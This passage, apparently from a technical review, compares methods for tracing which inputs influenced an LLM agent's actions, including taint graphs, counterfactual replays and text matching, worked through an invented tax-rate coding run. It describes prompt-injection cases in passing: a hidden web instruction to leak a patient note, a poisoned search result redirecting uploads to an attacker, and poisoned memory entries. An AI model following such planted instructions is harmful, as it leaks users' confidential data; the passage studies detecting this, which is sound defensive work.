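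NeuroTaint records its results in a Dynamic Context Provenance Graph. Each node is a tool call, stored with its arguments, labels and session. A label identifies the source event and has a confidence score between 0 and 1. Each edge holds a label, the kind of evidence behind it and the confidence. These edges are closer to stored derivation edges than anything FIDES or AttriGuard produces, because a reviewer can see each edge's source and why NeuroTaint drew it.

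NeuroTaint looks for content influence in four ways, starting with the one that takes the least computation:

- It adds a unique marker to each source result and checks whether the marker turns up in the sink's arguments.
- It measures the longest sequence of text that the source and an argument share, divided by the length of the shorter one. The threshold is 0.15.
- It compares embeddings of the source and the argument, here one for each whole passage. A similarity of 0.60 counts as a match, or 0.85 if the text came from stored memory.
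- It splits long sources into chunks and compares each chunk, so that one relevant paragraph isn't lost in a long page.

In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, a research agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to paraphrase a confidential patient note in its memo. The memo describes the patient's cancer treatment in new words, and the embeddings connect it to the page. Cai and colleagues say FIDES would flag this run only because a web page came before a report, and would also flag a harmless research run.

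The tests fit edit 7 less well. A marker appended to rates.yaml wouldn't appear in `TAX_RATE = 0.19`, and copying it there would corrupt the program. The shared-text test would probably catch the number. "0.19" is 4 of the 15 characters in the new line, a ratio of 0.27, so both rates.yaml and the test log would pass. If the path is a separate argument, AGENTS.md would pass with a ratio of 1, because it contains the name billing.py in full. The low threshold suits short arguments, but file names recur often in a repository, and every other file that mentions billing.py would also pass, whether or not it affected the edit.

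### The counterfactual query

For control influence, NeuroTaint uses a counterfactual query. It replaces one source's result with a neutral placeholder, such as a message that the search found nothing, and checks whether the agent would still call the sink with those arguments. If not, it adds an edge. If several sources lead to the same sink, NeuroTaint tests them one at a time and reports the one with the highest score, or two if they caused the call jointly.

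NeuroTaint runs this query only if the content tests find nothing. In edit 7 they would find the tax rate, so NeuroTaint would never check whether AGENTS.md had determined where the constant went. Any edge from AGENTS.md would have to come from the matching file name. If the query did run on rates.yaml and the test log, neither file would get an edge, for the same reason that leave-one-out scores both at zero.

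Cai and colleagues illustrate control influence with an agent that searches the web for instructions and then normally runs code. A poisoned search result contains an instruction to send everything to an attacker's address first, and the agent calls an upload tool instead. The call includes the attacker's address, copied exactly from the search result, although they describe such attacks as leaving no trace of the source's content in the call. The shared-text test should therefore catch it, even at the stricter threshold of 0.40 that NeuroTaint uses for this kind of flow. Because the source determined both the tool and one of its arguments, the example is weak evidence that the causal query is needed.

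Cai and colleagues appear to have another model predict what the agent would have done, rather than running the agent again. One passage in their paper describes re-querying the agent without the malicious email. But in the prompt they print, an auditing model receives both versions of the history and must judge whether the agent would still make the call, giving a confidence from 0 to 1 and a short explanation. They also attribute the cost of these queries to a model on the auditor's side. The confidence on the edge would then be that model's own estimate, which Cai and colleagues caution is not a calibrated probability.

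Predicting whether an agent would still act may be much less reliable than rerunning it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reran three agents on 43 cases with one decisive record withheld. The probability of acting fell by 37 to 45 percentage points, but the agents still acted in about half of the completed runs. An auditing model reading the log might well expect a sensible agent to stop when the decisive record is missing, and it would then draw many edges that a rerun would not confirm.

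An edge's confidence score also has no fixed meaning. A score of 0.9 could be a proportion of shared text, a similarity between embeddings or a model's rating of its own answer, so sorting the edges by confidence would mix these measures. The kind of evidence, which NeuroTaint stores alongside the score, is more useful to a reviewer.

### Memory between sessions

An agent can save text in one session and read it back in another, after the first session's log has closed. In Cai and colleagues' third example, an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast on day 1. On day 4 a user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the forecast and copies the figure. Each session looks harmless alone. NeuroTaint saves the labels with the stored text, saves the whole graph to disk, and restores both when the next session begins. Retrieving the forecast only puts its original source back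 on the list of candidates. The content tests or the causal query then determine whether to add an edge to the report.

Suppose the billing agent saved its note about the tax rate and used it a month later to write an invoice template. A log of the later session would show a read of the memory store but no trace of rates.yaml. With the label stored beside the note, a search from the faulty file could reach the template, provided the label was right when the agent saved the note. If the label names everything in the context at that time, as under the join rule, the explosion carries over to the next session. If it names only matched sources, any source missed in the first session is also missing from all later ones, and their logs can't restore it.

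*The Misattribution Gap* (2026) instead tests stored entries by rerunning the system without them. It covers agents whose memory an attacker has poisoned with entries that look harmless, none of which were identified by a tool that judged entries by their content. The procedure removes candidate entries, starting with those the agent retrieves most often, and attributes the harm to the first entry whose removal stops it. It failed in three cases, all with the same model, because the agent had accumulated clinical vocabulary and kept producing medical-record identifiers from it after the poisoned entry was gone. A label saved with the entry would still have recorded where the text came from.

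### TaintBench

Cai and colleagues also built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 open-source agent frameworks. Half are designed so that a source influences a sink, and in the other half it doesn't, although both may appear. With GPT-4.1-mini as the agent and a majority vote over five runs, NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921, a recall of 0.935 and an F1 of 0.928. FIDES had an F1 of 0.522. The table shows how many scenarios each got right.

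| Type of scenario | Scenarios | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied wording or markers | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Small part of a long source | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Control influence | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Other influence | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| Source and sink, no influence | 140 | 139 | 46 |
| Clean runs | 40 | 40 | 40 |
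| Same topic, no influence | 14 | 0 | 5 |
| Answer known from training | 6 | 5 | 3 |

NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the sink's text was on the same topic as a source that had not influenced it. These scenarios are the closest to a coding agent's work, because the files an agent opens for one task in one repository nearly always share a topic. They make up only 7% of the negative scenarios, so they barely affect the overall results. If they had made up half of the negatives and the error rates had stayed the same, precision would have been about 0.65.

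The embedding thresholds also cast doubt on the precision figure. Cai and colleagues use 0.60 in general but 0.95 for what they call safe-control policies. If the higher threshold applies to scenarios without influence, it made false positives less likely in exactly those scenarios.

FIDES is a poor baseline here. Costa and colleagues designed it to block actions, not to detect influence in a finished log, and its join rule shouldn't miss an untrusted input in the planner's history. Its recall was 0.54, so the version in this comparison did something narrower. Cai and colleagues describe it as relying on labelled tools and the paths between them. It flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which looks more like a setup problem than a property of the method. Flagging all 400 scenarios would have scored an F1 of 0.667, higher than FIDES did. NeuroTaint and FIDES scored almost the same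 on InjecAgent and ToolEmu, other groups' benchmarks that label unsafe actions.

The labels come from each scenario's design. Two of the researchers reviewed all the templates and a selection of runs before comparing the detectors, but nobody tested the labels by removing the source and rerunning the agent. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547, which Cai and colleagues attribute partly to the stronger model refusing the planted request. If the agent ignores the source, the scenario still counts as one where the source had influence, so the benchmark can't separate NeuroTaint's misses from the agent's refusals.

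TaintBench also scores whole scenarios, so a detector gets credit for noticing that influence occurred. The 0.928 score doesn't show whether the detector would choose rates.yaml from among 21 reads when attributing edit 7.

NeuroTaint's low overhead is easier to accept. An audit takes 0.25 seconds per execution unit on average and runs afterwards, so it delays nothing. Where Cai and colleagues had token counts, a causal query averaged 457 tokens. That is a few hundred words for both versions of the history, so the histories must have been very short. The results of 21 file reads would be many times longer. The owner would have to pay for that text in every query, or shorten it and risk losing the file that mattered.

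## Replaying an agent's run with one step changed

If someone deletes rates.yaml from the context just before edit 7 of the invented tax-rate run, the context still contains the agent's own note, "the rate is 0.19", which the agent may have copied from that file. To find influence that passed through the note, the owner of the billing program has to go back to the point where the agent read rates.yaml, change what it read, and rerun the agent from there. Rerunning an agent from a saved point is called a replay.

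### Direct and mediated effects

A source's direct effect on a write is the effect it has when the agent's steps in between are unchanged. Its mediated effect comes from changing those steps, and its total effect combines the two. If the agent took the number in edit 7 entirely from its note on rates.yaml, the file had a mediated effect on the edit but no direct one.

The file rates.yaml could have influenced edit 7 by routes other than the note. A comment in it might have led the agent to open another file or to plan the edit. The influence could also have passed outside the model. If the program's tests load the rate from rates.yaml, the 0.19 in the test log came from that file too. Deleting text from the context can't reveal this, but a replay could if the owner corrected rates.yaml on disk and the agent reran the tests, because the new log would contain the corrected rate.

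Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, measures the direct effect by changing one step and making every later step repeat what it did in the original run. Subtracting the direct effect from the total leaves the mediated effect. However, the repeated steps may no longer make sense after the change. If the owner changes rates.yaml to 0.21 but keeps the note recording 0.19, the agent would probably not have written that note. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how likely the repeated steps were after the change.

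The direct and mediated effects can also work against each other. Mahale's example is a document that supports approving a request but also causes a later checking step to raise a flag. If the direct effect is −0.10 and the mediated effect is +0.40, the total is +0.30. The mediated effect is then 133% of the total, so it makes little sense to describe it as a share.

### Fresh and fixed randomness

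A model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so two runs from the same point can differ even if nothing has changed. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) deals with this by replaying a run many times and comparing the outcomes. Shah's system allows five changes: drawing an action again from the same model, forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the context, or switching models. The agent then decides all the later steps again.

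Mahale adopts the same five operations but shows that a step's total effect depends on how the replay treats random numbers. If Y is a score for the outcome and y is its value in the original run, the two versions are

fresh: average Y when step k and all later steps use new random numbers, minus y;

fixed: average Y when step k is new but later steps reuse their original random numbers, minus y.

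Statisticians call the fixed version common random numbers. Mahale compares the two on an invented chain of four steps, numbered 0 to 3, in which every action is either 0 or 1. Step 1 is a retrieval that returns 0 or 1 with equal chance. Step 3 is a tool call that copies the retrieved value with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise writes the opposite. Steps 0 and 2 are coin tosses that affect nothing. The outcome is

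Y = w × (step 1) + (1 − w) × (step 3), with w = 0.5.

In the original run, the retrieval returned 1 and the tool call copied it, so the outcome was 1.

| Step | Role | Total, fresh | Total, fixed | Direct | Mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No influence | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | No influence | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

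Redrawing step 0 with fresh randomness also redraws steps 1 to 3. The retrieval again returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5. Step 0 therefore scores −0.50, the same as the retrieval, although nothing depends on it. Mahale proves that these two scores are equal on every run of this chain, so no threshold can separate them. With fixed randomness, redrawing step 0 leaves the later steps unchanged, so its effect is 0. The redrawn retrieval returns 0 half the time, and when it does, the tool call copies the 0 and the outcome falls to 0, which gives an average effect of −0.50.

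The problem with fresh randomness arises partly because Mahale compares the replays with a single original run. The owner of the billing program could instead replay the run ten times with the original rates.yaml and ten times with a corrected one, using fresh randomness for both. If the file had no influence, the two sets of replays would differ only by chance. This comparison shows how the file tends to affect such a run, but not how it affected the original run.

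Replaying with fixed randomness can miss a step that matters. On about one run in ten, the tool call writes the opposite of the retrieved value. One half of the score then rises whenever the other falls, so the outcome is 0.5 whatever the retrieval returns. On those runs, the retrieval's total effect is exactly zero, although its direct effect has a size of 0.25. An exact zero requires the two halves of the score to have equal weights, which Mahale chose as the worst case. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the total effect would have a size of 0.1 on those runs and 0.5 on the others. In a real agent, effects would rarely cancel exactly, but partial cancellation could push a real influence below the owner's threshold for recording an edge.

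Even with good estimates, someone has to choose a rule for naming the responsible step. Shah picks the latest step at which resampling still changes the outcome by more than chance. In Mahale's test on 60 simulated runs of the chain, this rule named the tool call every time, while picking the step with the largest effect under fixed randomness named the retrieval in 52 runs. The results differ because Shah's rule finds where the outcome became settled, and the other rule finds the step that made the difference. On the tax-rate run, Shah's rule might name the note or edit 7 itself, but the owner wants to trace the cause back to rates.yaml.

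All of these results come from small chains whose answers Mahale worked out by hand. Mahale also planned to test, on a live system that makes regulated decisions, whether the steps that monitoring tools highlight are the ones that caused a decision. No such system was available, so the experiment has not taken place.

### Removing, replacing or redrawing

Removing a source is the simplest change, and ContextCite and leave-one-out both rely on it. Mahale rejects it because it puts the agent in a situation it would not normally meet. If the owner deletes the contents of rates.yaml, the record shows that the agent asked for a file and received nothing, and its next action may reflect confusion about this instead of the loss of the tax rate. Mahale points to a companion study of models' internal components, in which varying seven analytic choices, including the method of removal, reversed the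 conclusion for 73.2% of pairs of analyses. That figure covers all seven choices and isn't about agents, so it's weak evidence against deleting a file. Removal is also more natural in some settings than in others, since a search that returns nine results instead of ten looks ordinary.

The owner could replace the file with neutral text, as NeuroTaint does. This keeps the record's structure, but neutral text is hard to find. For example, if a search result says that nothing was found, a sensible agent will look elsewhere. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, suggest a substitute with the same number of tokens and turns, so that a shorter context can't explain the difference. Even this substitute may influence the agent. They cite *The Memory Curse*, in which researchers replaced nearly all of an 80-round game history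 with invented records of cooperation, and one model's cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%.

When a source is already known to be wrong, the best replacement may be its corrected contents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this a healed history. It tests whether the agent would have made a different edit if rates.yaml had been right, which is what the owner wants to know. It also helps when rates.yaml and the test log contain the same number, because correcting rates.yaml makes them differ. If edit 7 changed to the new rate, that would be evidence that the agent followed rates.yaml. But the mismatch could also make the agent stop and investigate, which it had no reason to do in the original run.

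Shah and Mahale mainly use the third option, drawing the agent's action again from the same model with the same input. This keeps the record realistic, because the model could have taken any of the resulting actions. But redrawing changes only the agent's decisions, not its sources. If the owner redraws the decision to open rates.yaml and the agent opens it again, it reads the same wrong number. So the test can show that opening the file mattered, but not that the wrong number in it did.

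Redrawing a step also shows no effect when the model always makes the same choice. When Mahale set q to 1, so that the tool call always copied the retrieval, the tool call's effect was zero by every measure, even though the call wrote the result. Mahale advises reading each effect alongside the share of redraws that changed the action. Coding agents make many near-certain choices, such as copying a number exactly, so uninformative zeros would probably be common.

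In *CausalFlow* (2026), a model that has been told how the run failed writes several corrected versions of a step, and the system reruns the later steps after each. The step counts as responsible if any correction turns the failure into a success. This is more useful for finding a repair than for finding the origin of an error. Rewriting edit 7 with the right rate would fix the billing program, so edit 7 and the read of rates.yaml would both count as responsible.

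All three changes can mislead when a failure requires two steps together, because each looks fully responsible when tested alone. Shah handles this with Shapley values, which average a step's effect over many choices of which other steps to hold fixed. In a synthetic run that failed only if two steps both went wrong, the two steps received 0.44 and 0.45 of a total effect of 0.91, and a third, irrelevant step received about 0. This takes many more replays than testing each step once.

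### Deleting one document from a search

In the largest of these replay experiments, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026, *Bridge Evidence*) deleted documents from a search agent's runs to test whether a document that helps answer a question is also one that the agent needed. This distinction is close to the one between corroborative and contributive attribution. In their example, an agent has to name the party of Hawaii's sixth governor. It first finds a passage that names the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. That passage alone doesn't answer the question, but the agent needs her name to search for her party.

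One study used 1,000 HotpotQA questions and an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B that could search up to four times. For each document the agent had read, the researchers deleted that document from the search results, kept everything before it and reran the rest of the search. They measured the changes in answer quality, next-search quality and number of turns, and combined the three into one score. Separately, they gave the document alone to a reader model and measured how much it improved the answer.

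Over 23,322 observations, the two scores were nearly unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026. In 35.72% of cases, the replay score indicated that the document had helped the agent although it did nothing for the reader. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call these bridge documents and point out that their share adds little information beyond the correlation. Since 36.85% of documents helped the agent and only 3.30% helped the reader, 35.63% would fall into this group if the two scores were unrelated. When the researchers replaced the reader with two standard search rankings, the share fell to 27.16%, but this test left out 59% of the observations because the rankings disagreed.

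It's less clear that a third of the documents helped the agent. On average, deleting a document slightly improved the answer and the next search but added 0.13 turns. The effects of deleting single documents varied widely in both directions, so some of the apparent help may come from the agent taking a different path after any change to its context. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and used the same hardware throughout, but they don't report replays with nothing deleted, or with an irrelevant document swapped for another. Either would have shown how much of the variation was unrelated to the deleted text.

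They also looked for the mechanism. Names that occurred mainly in relevant documents appeared in the agent's next search 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant ones. The count seems to include names that were already in the question, which would probably favour the relevant documents. A narrower prediction was that the names carried forward come especially from bridge documents. A pilot with 300 questions supported it, but the result reversed in the full sample.

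A coding agent could depend on a file in the same way. For example, a README might say that tax rates are kept in rates.yaml. The README contains no rates and shares no text with the edit, but without it the agent might never open rates.yaml. Methods that compare a write with its sources would miss the README. A test of the edit alone might miss it too, because rates.yaml is already in the context by then.

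### When a summary replaces the early reads

In long runs, summaries of the conversation add another route for mediated effects. *Context Compaction Theory* describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sends its whole conversation to the model with a request for a summary when the context is nearly full. The summary replaces the conversation. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and others do much the same, and each later summary builds on the one before. These agents often keep the full history in storage, but the model no longer receives it.

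If a summary replaced the early reads before edit 7, rates.yaml could not directly affect the edit unless the agent opened it again. The file would no longer be in the context, so it could not be removed. An attribution method could credit only the summary, which might keep the number but drop the file's name, so the owner would have no clue where the number came from.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, measured how much of earlier events' influence on an agent's actions survives a summary. They used AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, with MiniMax-M3 as both the agent and the summariser. At each decision after a summary, they gave the model either the full history or one of three shorter versions: the previous summary followed by the newer events word for word, the updated summary, or the previous summary alone. They drew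 24 next actions from each version and measured how far the mix of actions differed from the mix under the full history, with 0 meaning no difference. The difference was 0.149 with the newer events word for word, 0.233 with the updated summary and 0.289 with the previous summary alone. By this measure, summarising the newer events had about 60% of the effect of leaving them out.

That suggests that what an agent reads early in a run still influences it after a summary, though less strongly, but Min and colleagues didn't trace individual sources. Their result is an average over many kinds of information, and a summary may preserve a short number such as a tax rate better than the state of a half-finished task.

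They also replayed runs from 590 points where a summary had replaced part of the history, continuing for up to five actions with and without the new summary. With the summary, the agent ran into more errors and repeated more of its earlier tool calls, perhaps to recover information that the summary had made harder to use. Repeated reads matter for attribution because they create new direct routes. If the agent reopened rates.yaml after the summary, a test of edit 7 alone could detect the file's influence again.

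*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) uses a similar method to trace problems to individual summaries. Most summaries caused only a little extra work, and a small number caused the severe damage. But a summary that passed on the wrong tax rate would not necessarily cause failed or repeated actions. To find that kind of error, the owner would have to return to a point before the summary, correct rates.yaml, have the model write the summary again and continue from there.

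### Restoring the state a replay starts from

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should show the result of a replay, or use a method validated against replays. The replay should start from a restored mid-run state and change the history only in the way the explanation names. They object to explanations based on reading a finished transcript, because a reader can't tell a cause from something that merely occurred in the same run. They had two language models code summaries of 41 papers on agent failure. Depending on the coder and the definition, between zero and three of the papers restored a working mid-run state and continued the same agent.

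One of their proposed tests, which applies directly to the agent's note, keeps a text identical and changes only who appears to have written it. They cite *The Self-Correction Illusion*, which found that models openly corrected a wrong claim more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points, when it was moved from their own reasoning to a user, a tool or a memory. The agent in the tax-rate run might therefore question a wrong rate in a file but accept it in its own note. In that case, the note would have an effect of its own, beyond passing on the file's influence.

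A replay can change what the agent sees without changing its surroundings. If the owner corrects rates.yaml in the agent's history but leaves the old file on disk, the agent may open it again and find the old rate. Testing the file's total effect requires starting the replay before the agent read the file, or changing both the history and the disk.

An experiment by Pakhomov and Nijkamp shows how a restored state can be wrong without anyone noticing. They took 24 states from a test environment in which tool calls fail at random, and used a fixed program to choose the actions so that no model could add variation. They restored each state five times and continued the run from each copy. On all 24 states, the copies had identical fingerprints and behaved identically. But they behaved differently from the original run on 9 of the states when 5% of tool calls failed, and on 20 when 20% failed.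 The saved state lacked the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed, so every copy started the sequence from the beginning. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position too, all 24 states matched the original run. The program retried failed calls, so the final result was the same in every condition, and comparing only the outcomes would not have revealed the error.

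Before trusting a changed replay, a researcher therefore has to compare an unchanged replay with the original run, not just compare copies with each other. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Min and colleagues checked only that both sides of each comparison had run the same recorded commands, not that the commands had produced the same state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no mismatches in a few short tests of their own on AppWorld. They have designed a larger experiment comparing eight kinds of history but have not run it.

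To replay the tax-rate run from the read of rates.yaml, the owner would need more than a transcript:

- the exact input to each model call, including instructions, tool descriptions and the agent's notes;
- a copy of the repository and any other stored data at that point, including logs that version control ignores;
- the model's version and settings, and the software and hardware that ran it;
- the random numbers behind the model's choices and the tools' behaviour, or the means to generate them again;
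- every tool's result, and whether the tool can safely run again.

Mahale writes a record-keeping specification for needs like these. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, point out that text alone can't reproduce hidden state, irreversible actions or outside services that change. A replay can safely edit files in a copy of the repository, but it can do harm if it sends an email or charges a customer. Shah avoids the problem by using only simulated tools.

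The random numbers are the hardest item to obtain for a hosted model. Mahale cites a Thinking Machines Lab experiment in which 1,000 requests with the same prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts, because the calculation depended on which other requests the server was handling. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and the answers differed in all four pairs they could compare. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls gave the same answer when repeated.

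Saving the random numbers doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.5 and token B a probability of 0.3, and the random number is 0.55. The sampler picks B, because A covers the range up to 0.5. If a changed file raises A's probability to 0.6, the same random number picks A. Mahale calculated how often the two runs would pick the same token when 18% of the probability had moved between tokens. The best possible method picks the same token 82% of the time, but it needs both sets of probabilities at each token. Reusing the random number gave the same token between 0.4% and 63% of the time, depending largely on vocabulary size. These figures come from made-up probabilities, and Mahale has not tested the methods on a language model.

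So with a hosted model, the owner would have to use fresh randomness and many replays. If every read or edit takes one model call and the replays are as long as the original, replaying through edit 7 once from each of the 21 reads before it takes 294 calls. Regenerating only edit 7, with one source removed each time, takes 21. But once the owner knows that rates.yaml is wrong, they only need to replay from that read. Ten replays with the original file and ten with the corrected one would take at most 780 calls and would cover all the later edits.

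The owner would still have to match the edits in one run with those in the other. After reading a different rate, the agent might write the constant in edit 5, or combine two edits into one, so that no edit in the replay corresponds to edit 7. Comparing the finished billing.py files may be easier, but that would show which lines rates.yaml affected without showing which edits contained the error.

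## LMLineage, ContextRender and Agent-Sentry: matching what was written to what was read

Replaying the invented tax-rate run can take hundreds of model calls, and it works best when the owner of the billing program already suspects a particular file. It takes less computation to search the finished log for text that appears both in an edit and in something the agent read earlier. For edit 7, a search for 0.19 finds rates.yaml and the test log without another call to the acting model. Several systems build graphs in roughly this way. Their designers mostly wanted to manage an agent's memory or block attacks, so their tests measure how useful the edges are for those purposes and seldom check whether the edges are correct.

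### Matching exact values

*ContextRender* uses its edges to decide which old tool results an agent should see again. It splits each tool result into strings at spaces, quotation marks, brackets, commas, colons and slashes. It keeps strings that have at least six characters and contain a digit, an uppercase letter, an underscore, a hyphen or a full stop, but excludes ordinary capitalised words. When a later message or tool request from the model contains exactly the same string, an edge links that message or request to the first tool result that contained the string.

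If a tool returns the customer number C142XYZ and the agent copies it into its notes and then into a request, ContextRender links both copies to the original tool result. But if the user supplied the number and a tool later echoed it, ContextRender wrongly credits the tool.

The links also point to whole results. In one run on AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps, an agent looked up three roommates and then requested a payment from one of them, Troy. ContextRender matched part of Troy's email address and linked the request to the entire contact list. That helped the agent, which needed Nancy's address from the same list two steps later. But the link is too broad for tracing errors, because a mistake in Nancy's address would also flag the request to Troy.

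With GPT-4.1, adding this reuse signal to recency and relevance raised the completion rate on AppWorld from 72.6% to 75.6%, or five more tasks out of 168, with one run of each. The signal also raised the share of cases in which a needed result was still in view, from 61.6% to 87.2%. However, a result counted as needed if the agent later repeated one of its identifiers, which is nearly the same rule that ContextRender uses to draw its links. The test therefore can't show how many links are wrong or missing, as the paper acknowledges.

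*When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, linking an earlier tool output to a later request only when a web address, absolute path, file name, UUID (a long identifier) or hash (a short code computed from a file's contents) matches uniquely. These strings seldom match by chance, and requiring a unique match excludes file names that appear throughout the log.

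They tested whether such edges help find evidence, using 2,000 questions about 1,207 recorded agent runs. The tasks were invented, but the tools actually ran. A small neural network used the graph to reorder the search results, and a question counted as a success if the top 2,048 tokens of results included every passage needed to answer it. The success rate was 77.3% with the graph and 72.8% without it. For questions that needed facts from several places, the rates were 62.3% and 50.4%.

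Removing only the unique-match edges eliminated the whole gain, as did removing the edges that connect each request to its own arguments and results, or connecting the nodes at random. In all three cases, training found nothing better than the ranking without a graph. The unique-match edges therefore seem to help only in combination with others. Wang, Ju and colleagues had no labelled set of correct edges, and they say that a match shows reuse of text, not causation.

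### Matching reworded text

Exact matching fails when an agent rewords what it read. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) instead compares meaning using embeddings, as one of NeuroTaint's tests does. For each sentence the agent writes, LMLineage finds the most similar stretch of words in each input, then chooses the closest of these stretches. The sentence inherits the record attached to that stretch, which gives the type of source, its value (such as a file name or web address) and a confidence. LMLineage multiplies the confidence by the similarity and assigns the remainder to the model's own knowledge.

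Suppose the agent's note about the tax rate has a similarity of 0.9 to rates.yaml. Its record is then 0.9 for rates.yaml and 0.1 for the model. If edit 7 resembles the note more than any other input, with a similarity of 0.8, it inherits:

rates.yaml: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

model: 0.1 × 0.8 + (1 − 0.8) = 0.28

These similarities are invented, but they illustrate an advantage of LMLineage over removing sources from a single call. LMLineage carries the file's name along with the note, while removal misses influence that passed through the note. The 0.28 reflects differences in wording, not the share of the edit that the model supplied, so an agent that rephrases a fact from a file appears to have known part of it already.

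The main test used ten questions in Chinese, each with web pages, and 71 answer sentences that Hou and colleagues labelled with a model's help. LMLineage classified each sentence as coming mainly from the user's question, the web or the model's own knowledge. On answers from three other models, it was right for 66% to 79% of sentences. Those answers were scored against the labels for the original 71 sentences, and it is unclear how labels for one model's sentences apply to another's. When the researchers combined the ten cases into sessions of 3 to 40 turns, accuracy was 55% to 63%.

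The confidences were a poor guide to which source was right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.45 for identifying the source and about 0.18 for the simpler question of whether a sentence came from an input or from the model.

Hou and colleagues also compared each answer sentence with every input sentence. This took about 17 to 24 times as long and was right only 41% to 57% of the time, because a web page with thousands of sentences is more likely to contain a chance match than a question of two or three. A coding agent's inputs are similarly uneven, with long test logs and short configuration files, so choosing one stretch of text per input is a sensible precaution, but it isn't enough by itself. In 7 of 10 other test sessions, the user's question scored higher than the web page that the answer was based on, perhaps because answers tend to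 repeat the question's wording.

In one replay, LMLineage took about a second per turn on a GPU. On a CPU, with 41 documents and 70 output sentences, it took 168 seconds. It runs in parallel with the agent, so the agent doesn't wait for it.

### Asking a model for the sources

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) records the sources of every tool-call argument by asking the agent for them. The software adds instructions to the system prompt and two required fields to each tool's arguments. In one field, the agent names the earlier tool calls, or the user's request, that supplied the value. In the other, it says whether it copied the value word for word, derived it or generated it. The software removes both fields before the tool runs. Sequeira and Iqbal say that the agent's behaviour is unchanged, but the extra instructions and fields might affect what it does.

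*From Agent Traces to Trust* would class these edges as "declared", the weakest sort. Agent-Sentry partly checks them by searching the untrusted text that the agent has retrieved for each argument's value. This can expose an agent that attributes to the user an account number that came from an email. Agent-Sentry also warns when an agent claims to have copied a value from a trusted source, but the value is missing from that source and appears in untrusted text. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that these checks reduce but don't remove the system's dependence on the agent's reports.

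Agent-Sentry uses the resulting graph to decide whether to block an action. In its best-known result, it allowed 95.1% of harmless runs and blocked 94.3% of successful attacks from AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, but Sequeira and Iqbal had fitted its rules to the same runs. On runs held back from fitting, the rules allowed 87.1% and blocked 93.2%. A version that used machine learning instead of rules allowed 69.1% and blocked 91.2%. None of these figures measures how often the agent named the right source, because a defence can block an attack for a good reason even when some of the recorded sources are wrong.

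*ContextWeaver* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to identify the sources in a separate request from the acting agent's. The model receives the task, a list of up to 50 earlier steps with the start of each output, and the latest step. It returns the one to three steps that the latest step directly builds on, called its parents. ContextWeaver then follows these links backwards to choose which old results to keep in full.

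Wu and colleagues used this version in only one set of experiments. In the rest, a formula scores each earlier step:

score = 3 × (shared files) + √(shared identifiers) + 0.5 × (recency, from 0 to 1).

An earlier step qualifies if it shares at least one file or three identifiers, and the five highest-scoring qualifying steps become parents. A step with one shared file, four shared identifiers and the highest recency would score 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5.

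On 186 Python tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real code repositories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 66.5% when it kept only its six latest results in full, 72.6% with parents chosen by the formula, and 72.9% with parents named by a model. Kimi-K2.5 completed 54.1%, 62.7% and 63.3% under the same three conditions. Having a model name the parents therefore added less than one percentage point over the formula, which counts shared names.

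Another test shows that the choice of old results does matter. On 42 long tasks from the SWE-EVO benchmark, ContextWeaver completed 31.7%, compared with 19.0% when it kept the most recent results and 22.2% when it chose earlier ones at random. Choosing related results with an ordinary keyword search gave 32.5%. These tests show that older results related to the current step help an agent finish its work, but a result can be related and helpful without having caused the step.

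### The edges for edit 7

None of these systems has been tested on an edit like edit 7, but their rules suggest what each would find.

| Method | Basis for the edge | Likely sources for edit 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain search for 0.19 | The same value | rates.yaml and the test log |
| ContextRender | A distinctive string of six or more characters | The first result that mentions billing.py; none for 0.19 |
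| Wang, Ju and colleagues | A unique web address, path, file name, UUID or hash | AGENTS.md if no other result mentions billing.py; none for 0.19 |
| LMLineage | The most similar text | One of rates.yaml, the test log and the agent's note |
| Agent-Sentry | The agent's report, partly checked | Whatever the agent names for the path and for the new line |
| ContextWeaver with a model | A model's reading of the steps | Up to three steps, possibly including AGENTS.md |

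Only the plain search is sure to find both files that contain the rate, but it doesn't show which one the model used. ContextRender and the unique-match rule ignore the number, because "0.19" has four characters and isn't a file name or identifier. If the rate were 0.19125, it would be long enough for ContextRender, which would attribute it to whichever file the agent had read first, although reading order doesn't show which file the model relied on.

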